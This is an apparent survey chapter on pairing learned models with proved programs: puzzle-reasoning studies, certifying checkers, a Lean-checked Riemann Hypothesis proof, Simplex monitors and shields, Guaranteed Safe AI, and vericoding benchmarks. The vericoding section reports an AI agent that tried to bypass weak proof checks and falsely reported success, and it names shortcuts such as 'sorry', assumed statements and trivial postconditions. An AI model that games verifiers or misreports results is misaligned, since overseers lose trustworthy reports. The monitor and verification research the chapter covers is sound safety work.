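In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment measured the length of the answers instead of reasoning. He estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models had also stopped early and written that they were doing so to avoid a long answer. His strongest point was that the study had counted failures on unsolvable versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, as errors. That puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people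 and a boat for three.

Shojaee and colleagues later removed the impossible versions and the Hanoi tests with more than 12 disks. They replied that limits on answer length could not explain the main result. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, long before any limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which tested the same puzzle separately, reports that no model's answer was cut short. The evidence favours Shojaee and colleagues on the narrow question of whether the models made real mistakes.

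*BeyondBench* (2025) describes an error by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves to solve. At move 23 the model placed disk 5 on top of disk 3, which the rules forbid. More invalid moves followed, and at move 63 the output stated that all the disks had reached the target. An ordinary program that checked the rule before each move would have stopped at the error.

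### Why the errors build up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on a failure to reason. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt included a simple rule for choosing the disk: write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100, so it uses disk 3. They also numbered the disks in a random order so that a model could not copy a memorised solution. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves increased. It also fell on a different problem whose prompt contained detailed pseudocode.

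Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model's attention is always slightly off and that these small deviations add up over a long text. The output stays correct until their total crosses a threshold, because the model has to choose one token and a small deviation does not change the choice. The resulting formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula for a task of length c becomes

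accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

The table compares this formula, with r set to 0.0001, with independent errors at a rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | Threshold formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

The threshold formula predicts nearly perfect results on short tasks, then a steep fall as tasks get longer. It matched most of the measurements well, while the formula for independent errors did not, so success on short tasks is an especially poor guide to success on long ones.

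The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors were erratic. When the prompt made the model follow one specific procedure, the formula fitted the results again. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that, without such a prompt, the model may switch between procedures for numbers of different lengths. They also reduced errors in multiplication with a prompt that labelled each digit with its place. With these labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them.

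The good fit is only moderate evidence for the explanation, because the researchers chose r and q separately for each model and task, and other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The improvement from labelling the digits is more direct evidence that attention to the wrong tokens causes errors. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

If long texts are the problem, an ordinary program can keep the record and show the model only one step at a time. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), the program stores a list of instructions for the Tower of Hanoi. Each prompt contains one instruction, such as "move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3". The model replaces it with three smaller ones and indicates which instruction goes in the next prompt. The choice of algorithm can also matter. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models that learned to write out the position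 of every disk after each move handled longer puzzles better than models trained on the recursive program above.

### Following the steps or writing the program

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program for 15 disks instead of listing the 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, using fewer than 5,000 tokens each, though he ran too few trials for a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow programs because they wanted to measure reasoning, and such programs probably appear in the models' training data.

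Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. For someone who needs a correct list of moves, the program is clearly better, because it is short enough to prove correct for any number of disks.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may follow an algorithm for much longer, so the problem sizes at which these models failed are weak evidence of the limits of current systems. However, a longer run without errors is still a test result rather than a proof, and putting the pseudocode in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

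### "Why not just run the algorithm?"

In their 2026 position paper, He and colleagues propose requiring anyone who publishes work on neural algorithmic reasoning to answer this question with evidence. They see no need for a network when a well-defined task has a fast, verifiable algorithm. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) takes a similar view, treating classical graph algorithms as a controlled setting for studying networks and not as programs to replace.

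He and colleagues suggest checking five things before choosing a learned executor:

- whether the whole system has to be trained together
- whether the inputs are noisy or incomplete
- whether users need a certificate that the answer is valid or the best possible
- how likely the inputs are to change after training
- how much computing time is available

In their view, a learned executor is most justified when the inputs are noisy or come from another network, or when nobody can state the goal exactly. Chip designers, for example, often judge a layout by qualities that are hard to put into a formula, so a network may have to learn the goal from examples. A network can also exploit regularities that a general algorithm ignores, as when a delivery firm serves the same sites in one region every day. The case is also stronger when the task needs several steps of reasoning, because an ordinary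 network is often simpler for just matching inputs with outputs.

The finite-state network fails this test on the benchmark graphs because Dijkstra's algorithm gives the same answers without training. The network's value on these graphs is scientific, since it shows that training can produce a network that people can prove correct.

Researchers can train a model through an unchanged algorithm, as they do with predicted travel times, so wanting to train a whole system together is also not a sufficient reason to train a network to carry out the algorithm. He and colleagues describe a test that uses maps from the video game Warcraft. A network predicts from a picture of the terrain how hard each square is to cross, and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm then finds the route. He and colleagues leave open whether a network that carries out the search itself would find better routes on these maps.

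## Proved programs that check a learned model's output

An algorithm's proof of correctness usually doesn't apply to a network that imitates the algorithm. Developers can still get a guarantee by having a small proved program accept or reject each answer, however the network produced it. The proof covers only the small program, so it isn't affected by how large or obscure the network is.

### Answers that come with a witness

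In 2011 Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and two colleagues surveyed certifying algorithms, which return a witness with every answer. A witness is extra output that lets a simple program confirm that the answer is correct. Mehlhorn had learned the need for witnesses from LEDA, a library of algorithms he developed with Stefan Näher. One of its programs tested whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges. In 1993 the developers received a graph that the program had wrongly rejected, along with a drawing of it with no crossings.

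A simpler problem is whether two colours are enough to colour a graph's nodes so that every edge joins nodes of different colours. An ordinary program answers yes or no, while a certifying program returns either a colouring or an odd cycle, which is a closed route along an odd number of edges. It colours a starting node red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on in layers. If an edge joins two nodes of the same colour, both are in the same layer, and the program traces a path back from each until the paths meet. The paths are equally long, so together with the joining edge they form an odd cycle.

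The checker only has to examine the result:

```
if the answer is "yes":
    for each node v:
        if colour[v] is neither red nor blue: reject
    for each edge (u, v):
        if colour[u] = colour[v]: reject
else:
    if the cycle does not have an odd number of nodes: reject
    for each node u in the cycle, where v is the next node
          (the first node follows the last):
        if (u, v) is not an edge: reject
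accept
```

If the checker accepts a "yes", it has compared the colours at the two ends of every edge, so the colouring is valid. If it accepts a "no", the graph contains an odd cycle. In a valid colouring, the colours would have to alternate around that cycle. In a cycle A, B, C, D, E, if A is red, then B is blue, C is red, D is blue and E is red, but E is next to A, which is also red. The same happens in every odd cycle, so no valid colouring exists.

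Many of the algorithms described earlier have witnesses too. When binary search reports that 9 is absent from the sorted list 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, the neighbours 8 and 13 are a witness, and two comparisons are enough to confirm the answer. For shortest routes, the witness consists of the distances and, for each town, the previous town on its route. The checker confirms, for every road from u to v, that dist[v] is at most dist[u] plus the road's length. Adding these inequalities along any route shows that the route can't be shorter than the recorded distance. The previous towns show that a route of that length exists, provided all lengths are positive.

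Checkers like these are short enough to prove correct by machine. Eyad Alkassar, Mehlhorn and colleagues published such proofs for several of LEDA's checkers in 2014.

### What the checker guarantees

The checker's contract is that any answer it accepts is right, whether the answer came from a certifying algorithm, a neural network or a guess. A program that rejects every answer meets this contract too, so developers also prove that the checker accepts every valid witness. Testing is still needed to measure how often the model finds one.

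The standard breadth-first search network of the previous section never got every node right on the largest graphs, so a checker for complete answers would have rejected all its output. The user would have received no wrong answers, but would have had to run the ordinary algorithm to get a right one. Pairing a model with a checker is most useful when an answer is hard to find and easy to check.

In that case, even an unreliable model can be useful. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one right answer, which the checker picks out. Repetition also makes a faulty checker more dangerous. A checker that wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one if it is given a thousand bad answers. If the model is trained against the checker, bad answers may be accepted more often than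 this, because training rewards the model for finding the checker's mistakes.

Some answers have no known short witness. A colouring with three colours is as easy to check as one with two, but nobody knows a kind of witness that stays short for every graph that needs more than three. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. The answer is yes for n = 7,824, and the witness is a list of colours. The answer is no for n = 7,825, and the witness, which a program checked, took up about 200 terabytes, too much for a person to read.

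### The Riemann Hypothesis

A proof in Lean is also a witness, and Lean's kernel is the checker. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, predicts that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2, apart from certain known exceptions. This would put the tightest possible limit on how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

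Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof as an archive of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines and no comments. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, the argument builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps.

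People did not have to read those lines to trust the result, but they did have to read the statement that the lines prove. It is already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described this formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before the proof existed, so neither Claude nor Alpöge could have chosen a specification that was easier to meet.

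The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a record of his own checks. The table combines the main results from the communities' statement and Maier's account.

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The theorem is not the Riemann Hypothesis | Experts read Mathlib's definition, and two programs confirmed that the proved theorem matches it exactly |
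| The proof assumes something unproved | The main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and a search found no placeholders for missing proofs |
| A step does not follow | Lean's own checker accepted every file, and four independently written checkers accepted the proof |
| Hidden code in the files interferes with the check | The checkers read an exported copy that contains no runnable code |
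| Lean's logic has a flaw | Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof |

The last guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. The checks were fast for a proof of this size. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that con-leche took about three minutes and nanoda, a checker written in the programming language Rust, took about 28 minutes.

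The accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The communities list it among the programs that checked the export. Maier writes that, on the morning of 22 November, the kernel had accepted the files one by one but was still working through the complete export. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, was also waiting for one official comparison to finish. These gaps barely weaken the evidence, since other checkers had already accepted the whole export and none had rejected it.

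Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that the proof can be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. This argument leaves out the formal statement, which people had to judge. Separately written programs can also share mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. The proofs about con-leche and con-ron are valuable because they don't rely on the programmers having made different mistakes.

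The proof also covers the generalised Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It does not cover the versions of the hypothesis for broader families of functions, which mathematicians often call by the same name.

### A checked proof that nobody understands

Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. He said there was no paper because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many news reports repeated that figure, but he later admitted it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge expects most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explaining the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude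 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

In December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

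Others objected to the release itself. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released an incomplete rival proof on the same day after almost 12 years of work. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it, and by that definition Alpöge's files are not a proof.

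That argument is about the purpose of mathematics and gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and they now hold without that assumption, even if nobody can explain why the hypothesis is true. A programmer who calls a sorting routine similarly relies on its contract without reading the code. But a mathematician who wants to use the method on another problem needs an explanation, which a checker can't supply. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, so its verdict will very probably satisfy him, but he still has to work to understand the proof.

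People can sometimes understand an AI's proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had made sense of an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis.

Checking a formal proof can support a theorem without verifying the written argument published with it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

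The second result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists confirmed that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless further properties are proved. The kernel can't settle this dispute because it only confirms the theorem in the file, and people have to decide whether that is the theorem they wanted.

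### Monitors for learned controllers

A controller is a program that chooses a machine's actions, such as how hard a car should brake. If the controller is a neural network, a checker can examine each action before the machine carries it out. A moving car needs some action at every moment, so the checker can't simply reject a bad action and wait for a better one.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but has no proof, a simple controller that performs less well but engineers can prove safe, and a monitor that switches control between them. In 2001 Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller has a simpler backup based on the control rules of the older 747.

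The monitor relies on a set of recoverable states, which must satisfy two conditions:

- Every state in the set is safe.
- If the machine is in one of these states, the simple controller will keep it in the set.

Before each step, the monitor uses a model of the machine to calculate every state the proposed action could lead to. If all of them are recoverable, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. "The machine is in a recoverable state" is therefore an invariant, and it can be proved without any facts about the complex controller. An accepted action preserves it because the monitor has checked the result, and the simple controller preserves it by the second condition.

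Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. A car at speed v with braking strength b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which here is 40 metres. A state is recoverable if the wall is at least v²/(2b) metres away.

The car is 70 metres from the wall when the network outputs a proposal to keep the same speed for another second. This would leave the car 50 metres from the wall, which is enough room to stop, so the monitor accepts the proposal. The network then outputs the same proposal again. This time the car would end up 30 metres from the wall, too close to stop, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the simple controller brakes. After one second of braking, the car has slowed to 15 metres per second and is 32.5 metres from the wall. It now needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it is still in a recoverable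 state.

### Shielding

In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. They called the monitor a shield. Engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic and supply a simplified model of the surroundings with a finite number of states. A program then calculates the recoverable states:

```
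R ← all states that break no rule
while some state s in R has no safe action:
    remove s from R
```

An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in R. The loop finishes because R gets smaller on each pass. Every remaining state has at least one safe action, so the shield doesn't need a separate simple controller. The shield can either offer the model only safe actions or replace an unsafe choice. It also works during training, so the model can learn what to avoid without crashing.

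For rules such as "the water tank must never overflow", this calculation finds the largest set of recoverable states, so the shield interferes only when it has to. But each quantity added to the model multiplies the number of states. Ten quantities with 100 values each give 10²⁰ states, far too many to list. Engineers therefore have to leave details out of the model or use a more cautious approximation.

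### What can still go wrong

In 2019, Ankush Desai and colleagues tested Simplex-style monitors with SOTER, a system for programming safe robots. A simulated drone flew between random points for 104 hours, with its unproved controllers in charge more than 96% of the time. The simple controllers took control 109 times to avoid a possible failure. The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had decided to switch, but the computer did not run the simple controller soon enough for the drone to recover. Desai and colleagues expected an operating system with guaranteed timing to prevent such crashes. Their proof assumed that the simple controller would run on time, so the timing was part of the trusted base.

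The model of the machine is also part of the trusted base. On a wet road, the car's brakes might reduce its speed by only 3 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, it would then need almost 67 metres to stop. The monitor still uses a stopping distance of 40 metres, so it lets the car get to 50 metres from the wall at that speed. When the simple controller brakes from there, the car hits the wall at 10 metres per second.

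Another monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method derives such a monitor from a proved model. In this example, the monitor would detect that the car was slowing down too little, but only after braking had begun, which is too late. The monitor would help more if the car tested its brakes gently beforehand.

Engineers can instead prove safety for a range of braking strengths. If the range goes down to 3, the monitor lets the car keep its speed only when the wall is at least 87 metres away. If it goes down to 1, to allow for ice, the minimum distance is 220 metres. A wider range makes the guarantee more dependable, but the car has to drive more slowly even on dry roads.

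The monitor also needs a measurement of the distance to the wall. If another neural network estimates the distance from a camera picture, the proof depends on that estimate, which brings back the problem of specifying what a picture shows. A radar sensor with a known maximum error is easier to include in a proof.

### The proposal for advanced AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this approach to much more capable AI systems. Their design has three parts:

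- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability. For example, a verifier might prove that, according to the world model, a plan for running a power grid has at most a one in a million chance of causing a blackout. The AI system that produced the plan can remain a black box, as in the Simplex architecture, because the proof can be about the plan rather than the system.

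Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing can't provide enough assurance for systems that could cause a catastrophe. Tests cover only the situations the testers tried, and a capable system might behave differently outside testing. A proof covers every situation in the world model, including ones nobody has thought of individually.

Andrew Dickson argued against such hopes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He pointed out that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as those symbols describe it correctly. Engineers have good equations and wide safety margins for an aircraft or a bridge. The most serious threats from AI involve things nobody can model nearly as well, such as how a new molecule affects the human body or how people respond to persuasion. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the present state of the world that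 nobody can make.

Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. "Do not hit the wall" is easy to express as a formula, but "do not harm anyone" is hard to express because harm can be indirect or delayed, and people disagree about what counts. An error in the formula also becomes more dangerous as the AI system becomes more capable, because a system that can search more plans for one the verifier will accept is more likely to find a plan that satisfies the formula but violates what its writers intended.

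One reply from supporters is that the world model doesn't have to be exact. It can describe a range of possibilities, as with the braking strengths, and the verifier can require the plan to be safe in all of them. This is a good answer when the uncertainty is about a known quantity. It is weaker when the model leaves out something nobody thought of, because a range of braking strengths doesn't help if the wall can move. If the range has to cover everything that might happen in a complex society, there may be no useful plan that is safe in every case.

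Another reply is that nobody has to define harm in general. A specification can cover one system with a limited task, such as a power grid that must keep its voltage within set limits. Such a specification is much easier to write, but the guarantee covers less. A proof that a plan keeps the voltage within limits does not rule out other kinds of harm, and it offers no protection from a general-purpose AI system whose output no verifier checks.

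A third reply is that AI systems can help write the world models and specifications, which people can then inspect. The Riemann Hypothesis proof supports the idea that AI systems can take on the effort of writing, because it shows that one can produce a formal proof far longer than any people have written by hand. It gives much less support to the idea that people can inspect the results, because the statement of the hypothesis was short and experts had examined it before the proof existed. A world model for a hospital or a city would be long and new, and the capture the flag experiments showed that people can do badly at judging even short specifications.

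### How far the proposal had come by 2026

The largest public programme on this idea began in 2024, when the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme aimed to build "gatekeepers", systems that would check an AI system's proposals for specific uses such as running an electricity grid.

Of the three parts, the verifier was the most advanced in 2026. Checkers could process a 17-million-line proof in minutes, and neural network verifiers could prove narrow properties of large image classifiers. But they could not yet verify complete large language models, so a guarantee about such a model's actions had to come from a separate check on each action.

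World models and specifications were most developed where they could be taken from physics. In the 2026 verification competition, the winner proved most of the contracts about power flows but fewer than half of those about using a picture to estimate a vehicle's distance.

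## Learned models that write programs and proofs

In the combinations described so far, a learned model runs whenever the system does. Developers can instead use a learned model to write an ordinary program and then run only that program. The program can have a contract and a proof, like any program a person writes, and nobody has to prove anything about the model.

### From a game-playing network to a decision tree

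*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that has already learned to play a game. At each step, the tree tests a few conditions, such as whether the ball is left of a certain point, to select an action.

A tree trained only on the network's own games can play badly, because its mistakes lead to positions that never occurred in those games. VIPER therefore lets each new tree play, records what the network would have done in the positions that came up, and trains the next tree on all the examples collected so far. It also gives more weight to positions where a wrong action would do more harm. The weighting keeps the trees small. To play the Atari game Pong perfectly, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (questions and final actions), while an older method without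 the weighting needed 7,967.

The main proof was about a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. To prove that it never loses, Bastani and colleagues had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If every visit to the upper half leads to another, the paddle never misses.

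They gave this claim to Z3, the solver that Dafny uses, and it found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to select a safer action in such positions, and Z3 then proved in less than five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The proof assumes that the ball follows the simplified game's equations and never moves too slowly up or down.

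The researchers had no equations for the real Atari game, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree always wins. They proved only that its choice of action stays the same under small changes to five positions. Each check took under three seconds. Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds to check a neural network at four of the same positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

Harder tasks need larger trees. A tree that controlled a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly lower than the network it imitated. Bastani and colleagues reported no proof about it. *MoËT* (2019) combined several small trees and used a separate function to select the tree for each situation. But *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still describes the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural networks that choose actions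 as a major barrier to using them.

### From a request to a proved program

A language model can write the program directly. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give an example that shows what has to happen between a user's request and a proved program:

1. The request is to reverse the digits of a 32-bit integer and return 0 if the result does not fit in 32 bits.
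2. Someone turns the request into a contract. The precondition allows every 32-bit integer. The postcondition requires the output to equal a mathematical definition of the reversed number, which uses integers without an upper limit.
3. Someone writes the code. For a positive number x, it sets cur to x and res to 0, then repeatedly moves the last digit of cur to the end of res, returning 0 if res becomes too large.
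4. Someone writes a proof. The invariant is that moving the remaining digits of cur to the end of res would give the required answer. For 123, cur and res are 123 and 0, then 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321, and the answer is 321 from every one of these points.
5. A verifier accepts the proof or returns error messages.
6. If there are errors, the writer repairs the proof, or the code if that is at fault, and tries again.

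A language model can write the contract, the code, the invariant or the proof. In this case the researchers supplied the contract and the code. Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic released in September 2026, found the invariant and completed the proof in about two minutes, on its third submission.

Because the verifier rejects bad proofs, failed attempts waste only time and money, as long as the model can't get around the verifier. Dafny has a command that assumes a statement without proof, and Lean has the placeholder "sorry" for a missing proof. A model could also change the postcondition to "true", which every program satisfies. Developers therefore forbid these shortcuts and prevent the model from editing the contract during the proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that when the checks were weak, Philipp's AI agent tried to bypass them and reported success.

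### How often models succeed

In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published the largest early test, *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, which contains 12,504 formal specifications. They coined "vericoding" as a contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from a loose description. In vericoding, the model is given a specification and has to write both the code and a proof that the code meets it. Nine models each had up to five attempts on most tasks and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

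| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Verus verifies programs written in Rust. These programs use machine integers, so a model also has to prove that no calculation overflows. Dafny doesn't require this proof because its integers are unlimited. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did worst in Lean because the models had mostly learned to use it for mathematics.

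The researchers also inspected a random sample of the successful results. About 9% of the contracts were too weak, and a further 15% were poor translations from another language. The programs met these contracts, but the contracts no longer described the intended tasks.

Models have quickly become better at proving that existing code meets its contracts. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where the model only has to supply invariants and other hints, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system that repeatedly repairs its answers solved 725 of them, or 92.7%.

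*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps separately. It has 1,006 problems from programming competitions, each with a request, a contract, a Rust program, a proof and tests. The table gives the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored highest of ten models on each of these tasks, with one attempt per problem.

| Task | Supplied to the model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code | Request | 97.5% |
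| Write the contract | Request | 57.2% |
| Write the proof | Contract and code | 13.8% |
| Write all three | Request | 6.8% |

A single attempt is a harsh test of proof writing, since people rarely write a proof that a verifier accepts on the first try either. On a sample of 200 problems, up to ten rounds of repair raised GPT-5.5's share of accepted proofs to 48.5%, while ten independent attempts without error messages raised it only to 20.5%.

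Five months after the benchmark appeared, Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for the verification company Asymptotic, reported proofs for every problem in a slightly earlier version of it. They translated the 1,007 Rust programs and contracts into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes.

These results are not directly comparable with the 13.8%. The model was newer, could run tests in Lean without limit, and had up to 40 official submissions per theorem. The researchers therefore also gave it the benchmark's original task, with up to ten attempts, on the 50 problems with the longest proofs. It solved 49, including 18 on the first attempt. Proofs of these problems had been online since May, so they might have been in the model's training data, but nobody had published proofs in Lean.

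The proofs are about the Lean translations, so applying them to the Rust programs requires trusting the translator. The researchers ran translated programs from 105 problems on 19,555 test cases and found no difference from the Rust versions. They validated 658 of the translated contracts with tests and reviewed most of the rest, but for 178 of those they reviewed only a sample of 40.

This is strong evidence that current models can prove that short programs satisfy their contracts. Serbanuta and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the result applies to their customers' software, where someone has to write the contract from scratch. They also did not measure whether newer models turn requests into contracts more reliably than GPT-5.5 did.

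### Accepted programs with no postcondition

If a program has no postcondition, a verifier has nothing to prove about its result and can accept the program whatever it returns. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a kind of system that Yue Li and two colleagues published in 2025. A language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a translator turns it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the system with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten programs for each problem in three collections of programming exercises. The last three rows of the table are shares of the accepted programs.

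| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| No postcondition | 94.7% | 90.4% | 89.1% |
| Any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The verifier had still proved some properties of the accepted programs, for example that they finish. Most of them also worked, since 92.6% of all the HumanEval programs passed that collection's basic tests. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no proof that their result was right, which is what many readers would take "verified" to mean.

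The 2025 system's prompt gives the model an example to follow, which has test cases instead of a postcondition. Dafny assumes the test cases to be true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues do not regard this as a defect in the system, but they object to summarising such a system by the verifier's acceptance rate alone.

The 1.9% figure needs more care than the 94.7%. A program counts as tied to the specification if at least one postcondition mentions a function or predicate (a named true-or-false condition) defined in the separate specification file. This check takes less than a hundredth of a second, but it looks only at names. It rejects a good postcondition such as "the result is 2x" if the programmer wrote it directly in the code, and it accepts a postcondition that uses a named predicate that is always true. So 1.9% is not the share of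 programs with a meaningful contract. The count of programs with no postcondition does not depend on this check.

The researchers illustrate the weakness of the name check with a program that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, it could look like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) { result >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
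{
  result := 0;
}
```

The program returns 0 for every list, including [5, 3, 7]. The verifier accepts it because 0 is at least 0, and the name check accepts it because the postcondition mentions MaxCorrect. The contract is too weak in the same way as a sorting contract that requires only ascending order.

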